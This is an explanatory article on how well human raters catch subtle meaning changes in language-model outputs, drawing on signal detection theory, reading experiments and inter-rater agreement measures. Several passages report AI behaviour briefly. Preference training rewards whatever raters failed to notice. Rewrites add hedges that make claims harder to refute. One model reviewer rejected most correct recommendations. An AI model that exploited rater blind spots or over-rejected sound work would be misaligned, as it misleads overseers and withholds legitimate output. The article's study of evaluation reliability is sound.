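# How reliably human raters detect subtle changes of meaning in the outputs of language models

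## What a subtle meaning change is and how detection is measured

Raters, also called annotators, check language models' translations, summaries, rewrites and answers for errors. Companies and laboratories use their judgements to compare models, decide whether a text is fit for use, and train later models. Some failures are easy to see, such as a garbled sentence or an answer to the wrong question. A subtle meaning change is harder to see because only a few words differ and the text stays fluent and on topic, even though it now means something different. Most measurements so far of how often raters notice such changes come from research on translation.

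Take a short invented report about a drilling site:

> The county warned the operator about the site. Some of the wells lack a steel liner, and those wells may leak. Rock samples held roughly 1.5 percent water by weight. The operator has not stopped drilling. It must test every well each month, except wells sealed before 2010.

Each row below alters one detail and leaves the rest of the report alone.

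| Change | Original | Altered | A situation that fits only the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation dropped | has not stopped drilling | has stopped drilling | The drills are still running |
| "Some" to "all" | some of the wells lack a liner | all of the wells lack a liner | Three wells out of twenty lack one |
| "May" to "will" | those wells may leak | those wells will leak | An unlined well stays tight |
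| Added precision | roughly 1.5 percent | exactly 1.5 percent | The true figure is 1.49 percent |
| Agent swapped | the county warned the operator | the operator warned the county | Only the county gave a warning |
| Exception omitted | every well, except those sealed before 2010 | every well | The operator may skip a well sealed in 2005 |

All six altered versions are grammatical and plausible. Someone who read only the altered report would have no reason to question any of them.

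### When two texts differ in meaning

Two texts differ in meaning when some situation fits one and not the other, as defined in the last column of the table. The idea comes from the philosophy of language. Stalnaker's *Assertion Revisited* models the content of a statement as the set of possible situations in which things are as the statement represents them, and treats an assertion as a proposal to exclude the others. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) turns this into a test for edited scientific prose and is the source of the 1.5 percent example. The tester looks for a situation that the source permits and the rewrite rules out, and doesn't have to find out which situation actually occurred.

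A rewrite keeps the meaning of its source if both texts fit exactly the same situations. If the rewrite fits only some of the situations that the source fits, it makes a stronger claim, as when "may" becomes "will" or "some" becomes "all". If it fits all of them and others too, it makes a weaker claim. A common fault of the rewriting model in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) was to put a hedge before a number, so that "30%" became "roughly 30%", which is harder to refute. If the rewrite swaps the agent or drops a negation, each text fits situations that the other doesn't.

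Summaries need a looser standard because they leave things out on purpose, so S and R will almost never be equal. A reasonable requirement is that every situation that fits the source also fits the summary. A summary of the drilling report that never mentions the rock samples meets this requirement. A summary fails if it keeps the testing rule but omits the exception, because it then rules out something the source allows. Cutting words can make a claim stronger, which is part of why an omitted exception is easy to mistake for ordinary shortening.

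A change of style leaves a sentence true in the same situations, as when "is still drilling" replaces "has not stopped drilling". It is not always clear whether a rewrite has changed the meaning, and human annotators often disagree. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge lightly edited summaries. One edit changed "forced" to "instructed" in a sentence about European Commission staff who had to delete TikTok from their work devices. A strict reader could object that an instruction leaves room to refuse. The annotators accepted the edited summary, but they were checking it against the news article, not the earlier wording, and both verbs may well fit the article.

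A meaning change is different from a falsehood about the world. A faithful translation of a false sentence is false but contains no meaning change. "Exactly 1.5 percent" might turn out to be true and still add a precision that nobody measured. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the two standards conflict. A model is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is fictional and has no real address. This answer is true of the world but wrong according to the passage, so a rater has to know which standard applies before judging whether it is correct. Liu and colleagues also insist that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are separate claims. A checking procedure that removes hedges before comparing two texts could not detect a change from "may" to "will".

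### What the rater gets to see

Whether a rater can catch a change depends first on which texts are on the screen. Four arrangements are common.

In the most complete setup, the rater has the output and its source, either a translation with the original or a summary with the document. This is all the rater needs to find a meaning change, but locating the part of the source that corresponds to each claim is slow, since it may be in another language or deep in a long document. Laban and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 minutes of annotator time per item for one earlier collection of summaries.

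A rater who sees only the output can judge its fluency, notice internal contradictions, and compare its claims with what they already know. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a study of AI reviewers, shows which alterations can be detected from a research manuscript alone. Changing a speed-up from 2.25× to 2.5× in the abstract makes it contradict the results section. Adding "p = 0.08" after "significantly outperforms the baseline" makes the sentence statistically incoherent. Changing "may" to "will" in a short answer usually creates no such inconsistency, so at most the rater may feel that the claim is rather bold.

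In a side-by-side comparison, the rater reads a prompt and two outputs and picks the better output. If one output has "some" where the other has "all", the contrast can help the rater notice the word, but the rater needs the source or knowledge of the subject to tell which output is faithful. If both outputs contain the same change, comparing them does not reveal it.

Raters' side-by-side choices affect more than the texts being compared, because developers train models on them. A developer collects many thousands of records, each with a prompt, two outputs and the rater's choice. The developer uses this preference data to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. Training adjusts the reward model until it tends to give the preferred output in a pair the higher score. The predicted chance that a rater prefers output A to output B is usually calculated as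 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score, so only the difference between the scores matters. The developer then has the language model write many new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person reads most of those answers. Training therefore pushes the language model towards whatever raters noticed and liked, and it doesn't penalize meaning changes that they overlooked.

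In the remaining arrangement, the rater compares a text before and after editing. The two versions may share nearly all their words, so the rater (or software that highlights differences) can go straight to the few that changed. This helps less when a language model does the editing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares human and model revisions of the same essays, and uses numerical representations of sentences to measure how far each revision departs from the original. The model's revisions departed further, even when it was told to make minimal edits. These distances also reflect wording and topic, so they do not count meaning changes, but they indicate how much text a rater would have to compare afresh.

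Kaliutau tested whether rewording the surrounding text makes a changed meaning harder to detect. The same altered sentence appeared either in an otherwise unchanged passage or in one where a model had reworded everything else. All four judges, which were language models, approved the alteration 23 to 60 percentage points more often in the reworded passage. The experiment does not show whether people make the same mistake.

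### Hits, false alarms and d′

Reporting a real change is a hit, and failing to report one is a miss. Reporting a change in an unchanged item is a false alarm, and reporting no change in such an item is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of real changes that the rater reports. The false alarm rate is the share of unchanged items that the rater reports as changed.

Neither number means much by itself, since a rater who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Beyond Accuracy*. They had five language models review recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. The models caught at least 99% of the errors, but one of them also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and 96% when each came with a long account of how carefully someone had checked it. If the study had used only flawed recommendations, this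 model would have looked almost perfect.

Signal detection theory measures a rater's ability to tell changed items from unchanged ones separately from their readiness to say "changed". In the model, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, each item gives the rater an impression of some strength, in this case of how wrong the text looks. Changed items look more wrong on average, but the two groups overlap because some changes are hard to notice and some unchanged sentences look odd. The rater reports a change whenever the impression is stronger than a threshold called the criterion. Lowering the criterion increases both hits and false alarms. Hits can rise while false alarms fall only if the overlap shrinks.

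Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups in units of their standard deviation:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For example, 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. A d′ of 0 means the rater cannot tell changed from unchanged items. A second measure, c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], gives the rater's criterion. It is positive for a rater who leans towards answering "unchanged" and negative for one who leans towards "changed".

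Suppose two raters check the same texts:

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 60% | 10% | 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Rater B | 80% | 25% | 0.84 − (−0.67) = 1.52 | −0.08 |

A and B tell changed from unchanged text about equally well (both have a d′ of about 1.5). B has a much higher hit rate only because B is readier to report a change. Accuracy would not reveal this either, because which reader scores higher depends on the proportion of changed items, while d′ stays the same. If half the items are changed, A is right 75% of the time and B 77.5%. If only 50 segments in 1,000 are changed, A is right on 88.5% of the 1,000 and B on about 75%, because B raises about 238 false alarms and A only 95.

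Which of the two to employ depends on how common changes are and what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which sets out the theory behind a commercial test of work with AI, gives the standard result for people checking AI drafts. The rater should report an error when the evidence is at least β* times likelier to come from a faulty item than from a sound one, where

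β* = [P(sound) / P(faulty)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

With 50 changed segments in 1,000, the first factor is 19. If the stakes on both sides are equal, a rater should flag a segment only on strong evidence, and will miss many changes as a result. In a drug leaflet, where a miss may do far more harm than a needless second look, β* falls and B's habits become the sensible ones. If a test scores only hits, raters can score higher by flagging more segments, whatever the stakes.

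Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is independent of the criterion only if raters' impressions of changed and unchanged items follow normal curves with the same spread, which researchers can check with graded answers but not with yes-or-no answers. A rater with no false alarms would get an infinite d′, so researchers commonly add 0.5 to each of the counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. Calculating d′ also requires unchanged items, because without them there is no false alarm rate.

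Leaving out items with no change can lead researchers to mistake caution for a failure to notice. In studies of people who fail to notice an unexpected object in plain view, psychologists had long taken the answer "no, I noticed nothing" as proof of not seeing. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) added trials in which no object appeared. In one experiment, 71% of viewers reported something when an object was there and 7% when it was not, which gives a c of 0.45. As a group, the viewers leaned towards "no", so some of the apparent blindness may have been caution. Raters who half notice a changed word and decide not to report it would produce the same pattern.

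### Planted and natural errors

To compute a hit rate, researchers must know where the changes are, so they plant them. Kaliutau replaced one short span in each of 80 passages: 40 edits changed words such as "may", 29 changed words of frequency or quantity, and 11 changed precision. Laban and colleagues took summaries that an annotator had judged consistent with the source document, had a language model produce many small edits of each, and asked the same annotator which edits had introduced an inconsistency. Asking a model to plant the errors itself can fail. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, the model refused to state a falsehood and sometimes explained why, which revealed the planted error. The designers now use code to insert the errors after the model has replied.

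Natural errors, the ones that models make unprompted, have no such answer key. The only record of them is what earlier readers marked, and those readers were doing the task under study. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) re-examined 108 error marks by human annotators and judged 45.3% of them correct. Readers also miss errors. Laban and colleagues looked at 101 summaries that a benchmark listed as consistent with their source but that GPT-4 had called inconsistent. In 80 of them, GPT-4's explanation identified a real inconsistency, at least in part. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined summaries that humans had labelled faithful but in which five language models had all flagged the same sentence. An annotator re-read 78 such sentences and found 61 of them unsupported.

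These re-checks prove that raters miss natural errors, but they cannot show how often, because errors that neither the raters nor the re-checkers found are not counted. Natural errors are suited to studying which mistakes models make and what raters report in ordinary work. Evidence on the share of changes that raters catch has to come mainly from planted changes.

Planting changes has its own distortions, partly because the answer key covers only the planted change. When Kaliutau had 24 of the reworded passages reviewed, 20 showed a possible further shift of meaning, so a judge who objected to something else might have been right. Asking judges for their reasons helps, and Chen and colleagues did this to check whether each rejection named the planted fault. Cleaning the answer key can also remove hard cases. Laban and colleagues discarded the roughly 6% of edited summaries that annotators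 called borderline, which included edits open to interpretation, and this presumably removed some of the subtlest changes.

Raters' expectations also affect how often they flag errors. In the finished collection, 63% of the summaries were inconsistent, compared with 17.8% of the unedited summaries that ChatGPT wrote for the project. With equal stakes, the formula for β* gives an ideal threshold of about 4.6 at the 17.8% rate and 0.6 at the 63% rate. Raters who realise that most items are faulty have good reason to flag more, and their hit rate will then be higher than it would be in their ordinary work.

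## Why readers overlook changed words

A rater has to notice a changed word before deciding whether to flag it. Psychologists measure how often readers notice such changes with a procedure called text change-detection. The participant reads a short passage at their own pace and presses a key. The passage then reappears, either unchanged or with one word replaced. After reading it again, the participant says whether anything changed and, if so, which word. The first version is no longer on screen, so the participant has to compare the new text with a memory of the old one. Researchers take a missed change as a sign that the reader took in the original word only roughly.

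### Focus and relevance

Sturt, Sanford and colleagues used this procedure in two experiments in *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (2004). The new word was either related to the original, as when "cider" became "beer", or unrelated, as when "cider" became "music". The researchers also varied whether the original word was in focus, meaning that the wording singled it out as the point of the sentence. "It was the cider that Tom spilled" puts the cider in focus, and so does an earlier sentence that raises the question of which drink Tom spilled. Readers noticed related changes more often when the original word was in focus, but focus made no difference to how often they noticed unrelated changes.

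Sturt and colleagues attribute this to how specific a meaning the reader stores. Someone who reads "cider" without much attention may remember little more than "a drink". "Beer" fits that memory, so nothing seems wrong. If focus leads the reader to store the more specific meaning, "beer" conflicts with it, while "music" conflicts with both meanings.

Bohan and Filik (*Perspective effects during reading*, 2017) tested whether a reader's interest in one character works in the same way. They gave 32 students 24 four-sentence stories, each about two characters, and told them whose perspective to take. In one story, John and Jane attend a weekend cookery school, and John thinks he is good at making cakes. When the story was shown a second time, "cakes" was replaced with "buns" (a close change) or "sweets" (a distant one). The typeface also changed from Arial to Times New Roman, so that readers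 could not spot the new word by its appearance. The students also read 48 filler stories, so that half of all the stories contained a change.

| Changed word concerns | Close changes caught | Distant changes caught |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's own character | 49% | 80% |
| The other character | 34% | 60% |

Even when the word concerned their own character, readers missed half of the close changes. They still followed the stories, answering 95% of the comprehension questions correctly. A typical question was "What is John good at making?" Readers saw it after the second showing, so they could answer from the new version without remembering the cakes in the first. Readers can therefore understand both versions of a text without noticing that their meanings differ.

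Relevance helped readers detect both close and distant changes in meaning, whereas focus had helped only with close ones. Bohan and Filik consider that the two may work differently, but they also suggest a ceiling effect. In the earlier focus experiments, readers seem to have caught nearly 100% of the distant changes with or without focus, which left no room for improvement. If this fully explains the difference, focus may simply draw attention to a word, and the idea that it sharpens the stored meaning loses its main support. Under either explanation, readers catch more of the close changes when something directs them to the word.

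The paper gives no false alarm rate, so readers can't calculate d′, which measures sensitivity separately from response bias. Participants had to name the changed word, which makes lucky guesses rare, but some of the misses may reflect caution rather than a failure to notice. Some of the close changes also barely alter the meaning. In one story "soup" became "broth", and in a second experiment "spacious" became "roomy", which a rater could overlook without harm.

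However, the paper's examples are nouns and adjectives, while many subtle meaning changes depend on small grammatical words. *Grammar is background in sentence processing* (Christensen, Kristensen and colleagues, 2020) used a version of the task that removed words between the two showings. Readers paid more attention to words such as full verbs than to grammatical words such as auxiliaries. "May" and "will" are auxiliaries, so a change from one to the other could be easier to miss than a change from "cakes" to "buns", although the experiment tested omissions, not swaps.

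A word's position in the sentence also affects whether readers notice that it has changed. *Forgrunding af ledsætninger*, by Christensen, Christensen and Jensen, reports a Danish text-change experiment in which readers attended more closely to a subordinate clause when it carried the main point of the utterance. Exceptions and conditions often sit in clauses that don't carry the main point, such as "except wells sealed before 2010" in the drilling report.

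### Comprehension that is good enough

The usual explanation for these misses is that people read for a purpose and settle for an understanding good enough for it. For example, someone who wants to know how the cookery weekend turned out loses nothing by remembering only that John bakes. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) describes a version of this explanation in which a quick, approximate way of reading runs alongside a slower, more exact one and often finishes first.

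The best-known evidence is a trick question that asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. People usually answer "two", even when they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson introduced this question and others like it in 1981, and participants who had the relevant knowledge missed the error in 52.3% of them, even though the instructions warned that some questions might be unanswerable. The effect disappeared when the question named Nixon instead of Moses. Moses and Noah are both male leaders from the Bible, and this partial match with memory seems to be enough for people to accept the question.

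People may notice the mistake but politely answer the question they think was meant, or they may not be trying. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, tested both possibilities in four experiments with 914 participants. They offered "can't say" as an answer to every question, so participants didn't have to go along with the mistake to be polite. Participants still fell for 54% of the trick questions, and for 52% when the researchers left out questions whose subject a participant turned out not to know.

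In one experiment, the chance to earn up to €12 hardly improved students' ability to tell faulty questions from sound ones. Students who could earn this money for correct answers, and lost some for wrong ones, fell for 8.05 of 20 trick questions on average, against 9.58 among students with no such incentive. The best-paid group correctly chose "can't say" for 45% of the trick questions and the group with no incentive for 40%, while both groups wrongly chose it for about 11% of the ordinary questions. Those averages correspond to a d′, which measures how well the students told the two kinds of question apart, of roughly 1.1 with the incentive and 1.0 without it. Knowledge of the subject does reduce the illusion. Cantor and Marsh (2017) found this in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, when they tested people on contradictions within their own field.

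In the Moses illusion, readers see one text and have no source to compare it with. A rater who sees only a model's output is in much the same position. If raters accept words that only partially match what they know, they would miss errors such as a summary crediting a discovery to the wrong member of the right research group.

### Difficult sentences and limited memory

Readers notice fewer changes in sentences that are hard to process. Sanford, Sanford and colleagues (2005), in *Depth of lexical-semantic processing and sentential load*, compared easier relative clauses, such as "the clerk who trained the manager", with harder ones, such as "the clerk who the manager trained". In other experiments they varied how hard it was to keep track of the people and things a sentence referred to. Readers caught fewer changes in the more demanding sentences, whether the new word was close to the original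 in meaning or distant from it, but a separate experiment confirmed that they still understood those sentences. The researchers suggest that a difficult sentence makes the word's meaning harder to retrieve when the second version appears, but no vaguer. Contracts, methods sections and dosage instructions are full of difficult sentences, and a rater who correctly understands the general sense may still miss an altered detail.

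Readers also differ in how much they can hold in mind. In their second experiment, Bohan and Filik had 30 students read a 60-paragraph story about a visit to a house for sale, some from a buyer's perspective and some from a burglar's. They measured each student's working memory with a standard test, in which people read sentences aloud and then recall the last word of each. They compared the 11 lowest scorers with the 13 highest.

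| Working memory | Reading as | Buyer's words caught | Burglar's words caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | House-buyer | 87% | 58% |
| Low | Burglar | 52% | 88% |
| High | House-buyer | 81% | 72% |
| High | Burglar | 74% | 75% |

Averaged over all the changes, the two groups scored similarly, at about 71% and 76%. The low scorers concentrated on what mattered to their assigned role and did slightly better there than the high scorers, but worse on everything else. Each row of the table is based on only about six people, so the exact figures are uncertain. If the pattern holds, what a rater catches depends partly on what they were instructed to look for. A rater asked to judge helpfulness and tone, for example, may miss a changed word that affects neither.

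Writers can also draw attention to a word. *Shallow processing and attention capture in written and spoken discourse*, by Sanford, Sanford and colleagues, describes devices that seem to make people process part of a text in more detail. Later text-change work includes italics and sentence fragments among these devices. Emphasis in an output may therefore influence which of its claims a rater examines.

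### Evidence that readers notice more

Readers are more attentive in some experiments. In *Change detection*, Kennette, Wurm and Van Havermaet (2010) showed people pairs of sentences in which a noun such as "flower" could become "plant", "rose" or "prince". The first two are subtle changes that matter in rating, because "plant" usually makes the claim weaker and "rose" makes it stronger. People who read both sentences in the same language caught nearly all changes of every type, whether or not the noun was in focus.

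The most likely reason for the difference is the amount of text. A single sentence is much easier to remember than a four-sentence story with two characters, and a reader who remembers the exact words doesn't need to rely on the gist. This is a guess, since nobody has tested the two sets of materials side by side. The difference does mean that the 34% and 49% in Bohan and Filik's experiment apply to particular passages and conditions and are not a fixed limit on human attention. Bohan's doctoral thesis, *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* (2008), likewise found that people's success at spotting well-hidden anomalies varies with processing load and instructions.

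Kennette and colleagues also tested bilinguals, who read the first sentence in English and the second in French. Participants again caught more changes when the noun was in focus and when the new noun was unrelated. The bilingual task more closely resembles checking a translation. Every word is different in the second sentence, so remembering the exact wording of the first doesn't directly help, and the reader has to compare meanings.

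*Non-native Readers Are More Sensitive to Changes in Surface Linguistic Information* (Bordag, Opitz and colleagues, 2021) suggests that fluent readers quickly forget exact wording. The researchers tracked people's eyes as they read German texts of 300 to 400 words twice. On the second reading, near-synonyms had replaced some of the nouns, and some sentences had switched between active and passive. Advanced learners of German slowed down at both kinds of change, while native speakers reacted only weakly to the new nouns. The native speakers were not making a mistake, because the changes hardly affected the meaning and participants expected questions about content and had not been told to look for changes. But their reading habits would be a handicap in a task where one word matters. The experiment did not test whether the learners would also catch more real changes of meaning.

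### When the text stays in view

Readers in a text-change experiment rely on memory, whereas many raters can compare the source and the output side by side on screen. This should raise the raters' hit rate, perhaps by a lot, but people also overlook errors in text they are looking at.

Huang and Staub (2021), in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?*, review experiments in which people read single sentences and then said whether each contained an error. Readers noticed about 90% of repeated nouns ("the swing swing"), 86% of swapped neighbouring words and 67% of missing instances of "the", but only 46% of repeated instances of "the". Some of these misses occur because readers' eyes skip short words, but even readers who had looked directly at both copies of "the" missed the repetition in about a third of cases. When they missed it, their eyes moved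 just as they would over a correct sentence.

Reading slowly does not reliably prevent people from missing errors. Adults who read more slowly were somewhat better at detecting some of these errors, but the correlations were weak. Children of seven and eight, who read slowly and seldom skip a word, noticed only 18% of the repetitions of "the".

Huang and Staub favour an explanation that differs from the good-enough account. On this view, readers treat the words on the page as imperfect evidence of what the writer meant, and settle on the likeliest intended sentence. By Bayes' rule,

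P(intended | seen) ∝ P(intended) × P(seen | intended)

On one account, readers infer the intended sentence from how plausible it is and how easily a slip could have turned it into the words on the page. Given "The mother gave the candle the daughter", readers tend to supply the missing "to", because the repaired sentence makes sense and writers often drop small words. They make fewer such repairs in experiments where many of the sentences are implausible. A reader who perceives an error before repairing it might be expected to pause, but readers' eye movements show no pause, which is a difficulty for this account. Huang and Staub suggest that readers sometimes hold two words in mind at once before fitting them into the sentence, which would allow a repair without a delay.

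Most of these errors break the grammar, which can alert an attentive reader. Replacing "may" with "will" leaves the sentence grammatical, so the reader has no such cue. If readers do correct what they see to match what they expect, a rater who has just read "may leak" in the source might even misread "will leak" in the output as "may leak". None of these experiments tested that.

A second look helps, but readers still miss most errors. Beucler and colleagues gave 100 people ordinary and faulty (Moses-type) questions and made them answer within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses. Participants spotted 20.4% of the faulty questions. When they saw each question again, with no time limit and nothing to remember, they spotted 35.9%. They got 92% of the ordinary questions right at that stage, so most of them presumably knew the facts. In 63% of the trials with a faulty question,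 participants were wrong both times. They were less confident in these wrong answers than in their right answers to ordinary questions, which suggests that some faintly sensed a problem but did not act on it.

Beucler and colleagues' participants had nothing to check the question against, but a rater with the source does. Looking back helps only if the rater compares the right words. A rater usually reads a sentence in the source and then looks for the same content in the output, so they still have to remember the sentence, though only for a few seconds rather than a whole passage. If they remember it as "some risk of a leak", both "may leak" and "will leak" will seem to match. Comparing word by word avoids this when the output is a lightly edited copy of the source, but not when it is a translation or a free summary, where almost every word is different.

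Rating is also harder than the experiments in other ways. Participants in the text-change studies knew that a word might have changed, and in Bohan and Filik's first experiment one had changed in half of the stories. Raters often work through longer texts in which such changes are rarer, and have to judge style and completeness at the same time. After many accurate segments in a row, a rater has little reason to check the next one against the source.

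## What agreement between raters does and does not show

In ordinary rating work, nobody has a list of the real changes, so researchers can't calculate the share that raters detect. Instead, they usually have two or more raters judge the same items and report how often the judgements match. High agreement is good evidence that the results don't depend on who did the rating. It is weaker evidence that the raters were right, because people who overlook the same changed word also agree with each other.

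### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement, but some matches happen by chance. Two raters who toss coins to decide between "changed" and "unchanged" will agree on about half the items. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, show how much chance agreement rises when one answer is far more common. If both raters choose at random but answer "unchanged" 95% of the time, they will agree on about 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the items.

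Researchers correct for this by comparing the observed agreement, Aₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, Aₑ:

(Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 when the raters agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often. In Cohen's kappa (κ), the expected agreement comes from how often each rater uses each answer. If one rater flags a share f of the items and the other a share g, then Aₑ = fg + (1 − f)(1 − g).

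Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Krippendorff's alpha is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the judgements were unrelated to the items. For two raters giving yes-or-no answers, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) reduces this to α = 1 − (n − 1)m / (n₀n₁), where m is the number of items on which the raters disagree, n is the total number of judgements, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of "no" and "yes" judgements. In the paper's example, Meg and Owen judge ten items and agree on six. Their 20 judgements include 14 of one kind and 6 of the other, so α = 1 − (19 × 4)/(14 × 6) = 0.095, which means their 60% agreement is barely better than chance.

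Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing judgements, and on a graded scale it can count a small difference between ratings as less serious than a large one. It estimates chance agreement from all the raters' answers pooled together, whereas kappa uses how often each rater gives each answer. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) object that kappa penalizes raters for flagging at similar rates. Artstein and Poesio think this objection is overstated. They too recommend pooling to find out whether other raters would reproduce the results, but they note that the two measures seldom differ much in practice.

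### When errors are rare

Suppose that two raters, Mara and Joel, check 1,000 segments of a translation and flag 50 each.

| | Joel flags | Joel does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara flags | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Mara does not flag | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The two raters each flagged 50 of the 1,000 segments, and they agree on 940, or 94%. By chance alone they would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.37. Alpha is also 1 − (1,999 × 60)/(1,900 × 100) = 0.37. If each had flagged half of the segments and they had still agreed on 940, kappa would have been 0.88.

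Most of the 94% agreement comes from segments that neither Mara nor Joel flagged. Joel flags only 40% of the segments that Mara flags. Artstein and Poesio show that when one answer is rare, kappa is close to this share, and they defend the low value. Raters who often agree that nothing is wrong but can't agree on which segments are faulty haven't shown that they can tell faulty segments from sound ones.

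Raters in real projects sometimes agree on most items but still have a kappa or alpha near zero. *BanTMedQA* (2026), a collection of medical questions and answers in Bangla, had two raters check its items. Each approved 95.0% of them and they agreed on 90.4%, but kappa was −0.011. *Exposía* (2026) reports similar results for the marking of academic writing, where alpha fell to zero or below because one marker imposed a few penalties that another didn't.

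Some researchers respond by reporting a different coefficient, such as PABAK. For yes-or-no answers, PABAK equals 2Aₒ − 1, which treats chance agreement as 50% however rare the errors are. It is 0.81 for *BanTMedQA*, but *BanTMedQA* states that it does not claim high agreement beyond chance. For Mara and Joel, PABAK would be 0.88, but the 0.37 is more informative about whether the raters find changes.

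However, kappa, too, depends on how common the changes are as well as on the raters' skill. For example, two raters might each catch 60% of changes and wrongly flag 10% of unchanged segments, making their mistakes independently. If half of 1,000 segments are changed, they will agree on 67% of the segments and have a kappa of 0.27. If only 50 are changed, agreement rises to about 80% and kappa falls to 0.11, even though the raters' skill is the same. Therefore, when changes are more common in one collection than in another, a difference in kappa is weak evidence of which team of raters is better.

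### The customary thresholds

Computational linguists commonly treat an alpha or kappa above 0.8 as good, and one between 0.667 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio trace this rule to a 1980 book by Krippendorff. An influential 1996 article by Carletta brought the rule into the field. Krippendorff proposed the lower limit very cautiously and later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". Medical researchers often use a more lenient scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial" agreement and Mara and Joel's 0.37 is "fair".

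Hayes and Krippendorff argue that researchers have to set these limits themselves by deciding how much unreliability is acceptable for their purpose. In their example, five people rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political candidate, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81, so the ratings would almost certainly meet a minimum of 0.7 but almost certainly fail a minimum of 0.8. Alpha for the same ratings is only 0.48 if every disagreement counts equally, however many points apart the two ratings are.

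A minimum level of agreement that suits one use may not suit another. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta of training a model on raters' labels. The model could learn well despite a lot of disagreement if the disagreement was random, but it had trouble even with high-agreement labels if the remaining disagreements followed a pattern. Raters checking for changes of meaning create such a pattern when they regularly overlook one kind of word.

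### Raters who miss the same change

Suppose that the translation contains 50 meaning changes and that Mara and Joel both flag the same 20 and nothing else. Percentage agreement is 100%, and kappa and alpha are both 1. Yet both raters missed the other 30 changes, so each has a hit rate of only 40%. Artstein and Poesio compare such raters to two witnesses who share a prejudice and are both wrong.

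The reading experiments suggest that raters will miss some of the same changes, because readers overlook many of the same things, such as a new word close in meaning to the old one or a detail outside the main point of the sentence. A guideline to ignore small differences of wording would probably add to these shared misses, raising agreement while lowering the hit rate. Letting raters confer also raises agreement. Artstein and Poesio warn that agreement among raters who confer, or who have worked together for years, does not show that outsiders with the same written instructions would reach the same judgements.

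Items with known answers offer a partial check. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, couldn't use agreement to judge their crowd workers, because they were studying sentences that people interpret differently. They made about one item in ten a hidden test on which more than 95% of 50 earlier workers had given the same answer, and they blocked anyone whose accuracy on these items fell below 75%. The workers' accuracy averaged around 92%. This method weeds out careless raters, but researchers have to plant subtle changes to find out which ones nearly everyone misses.

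### Why raters disagree

An agreement coefficient does not show why raters disagree. Suppose that "those wells may leak" in a drilling report becomes "those wells could well leak", and one rater flags the change but another doesn't. The second rater may have overlooked the change, thought it too small to report, or read the two phrases as equivalent. A second reading might fix an oversight and clearer instructions might fix a difference in strictness, but neither will resolve a real ambiguity.

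Differences in strictness show up over many items. Raters A and B in the earlier example had almost the same sensitivity, but with 50 changed segments in 1,000, A would flag 125 segments and B about 278. When raters give scores, researchers can correct for strictness by rescaling each person's scores to the same average and spread. Correcting yes-or-no flags is harder, because a rater who flags very little may be lenient or inattentive. Researchers need items whose right answer is known to tell which.

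Most evidence on ambiguity comes from natural language inference, a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. This is close to checking a summary, since a faithful summary should follow from its source. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 crowd workers rate each of 500 sentence pairs on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true", then put each worker's ratings on a common scale. If the remaining disagreement were only noise, the ratings of a pair should form a single cluster around the right answer. To test this, the researchers fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture of several to some of the ratings, and compared how well each predicted ten held-back ratings. About 20% of the pairs had a substantial second cluster. For example, people disagreed about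 whether swatting something has to be forceful.

Workers' ratings varied more when they saw a whole paragraph instead of a sentence, though the evidence that the ratings formed separate clusters was about equally strong in both cases. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this result exploratory, because longer texts also take more effort and could lead to more careless answers.

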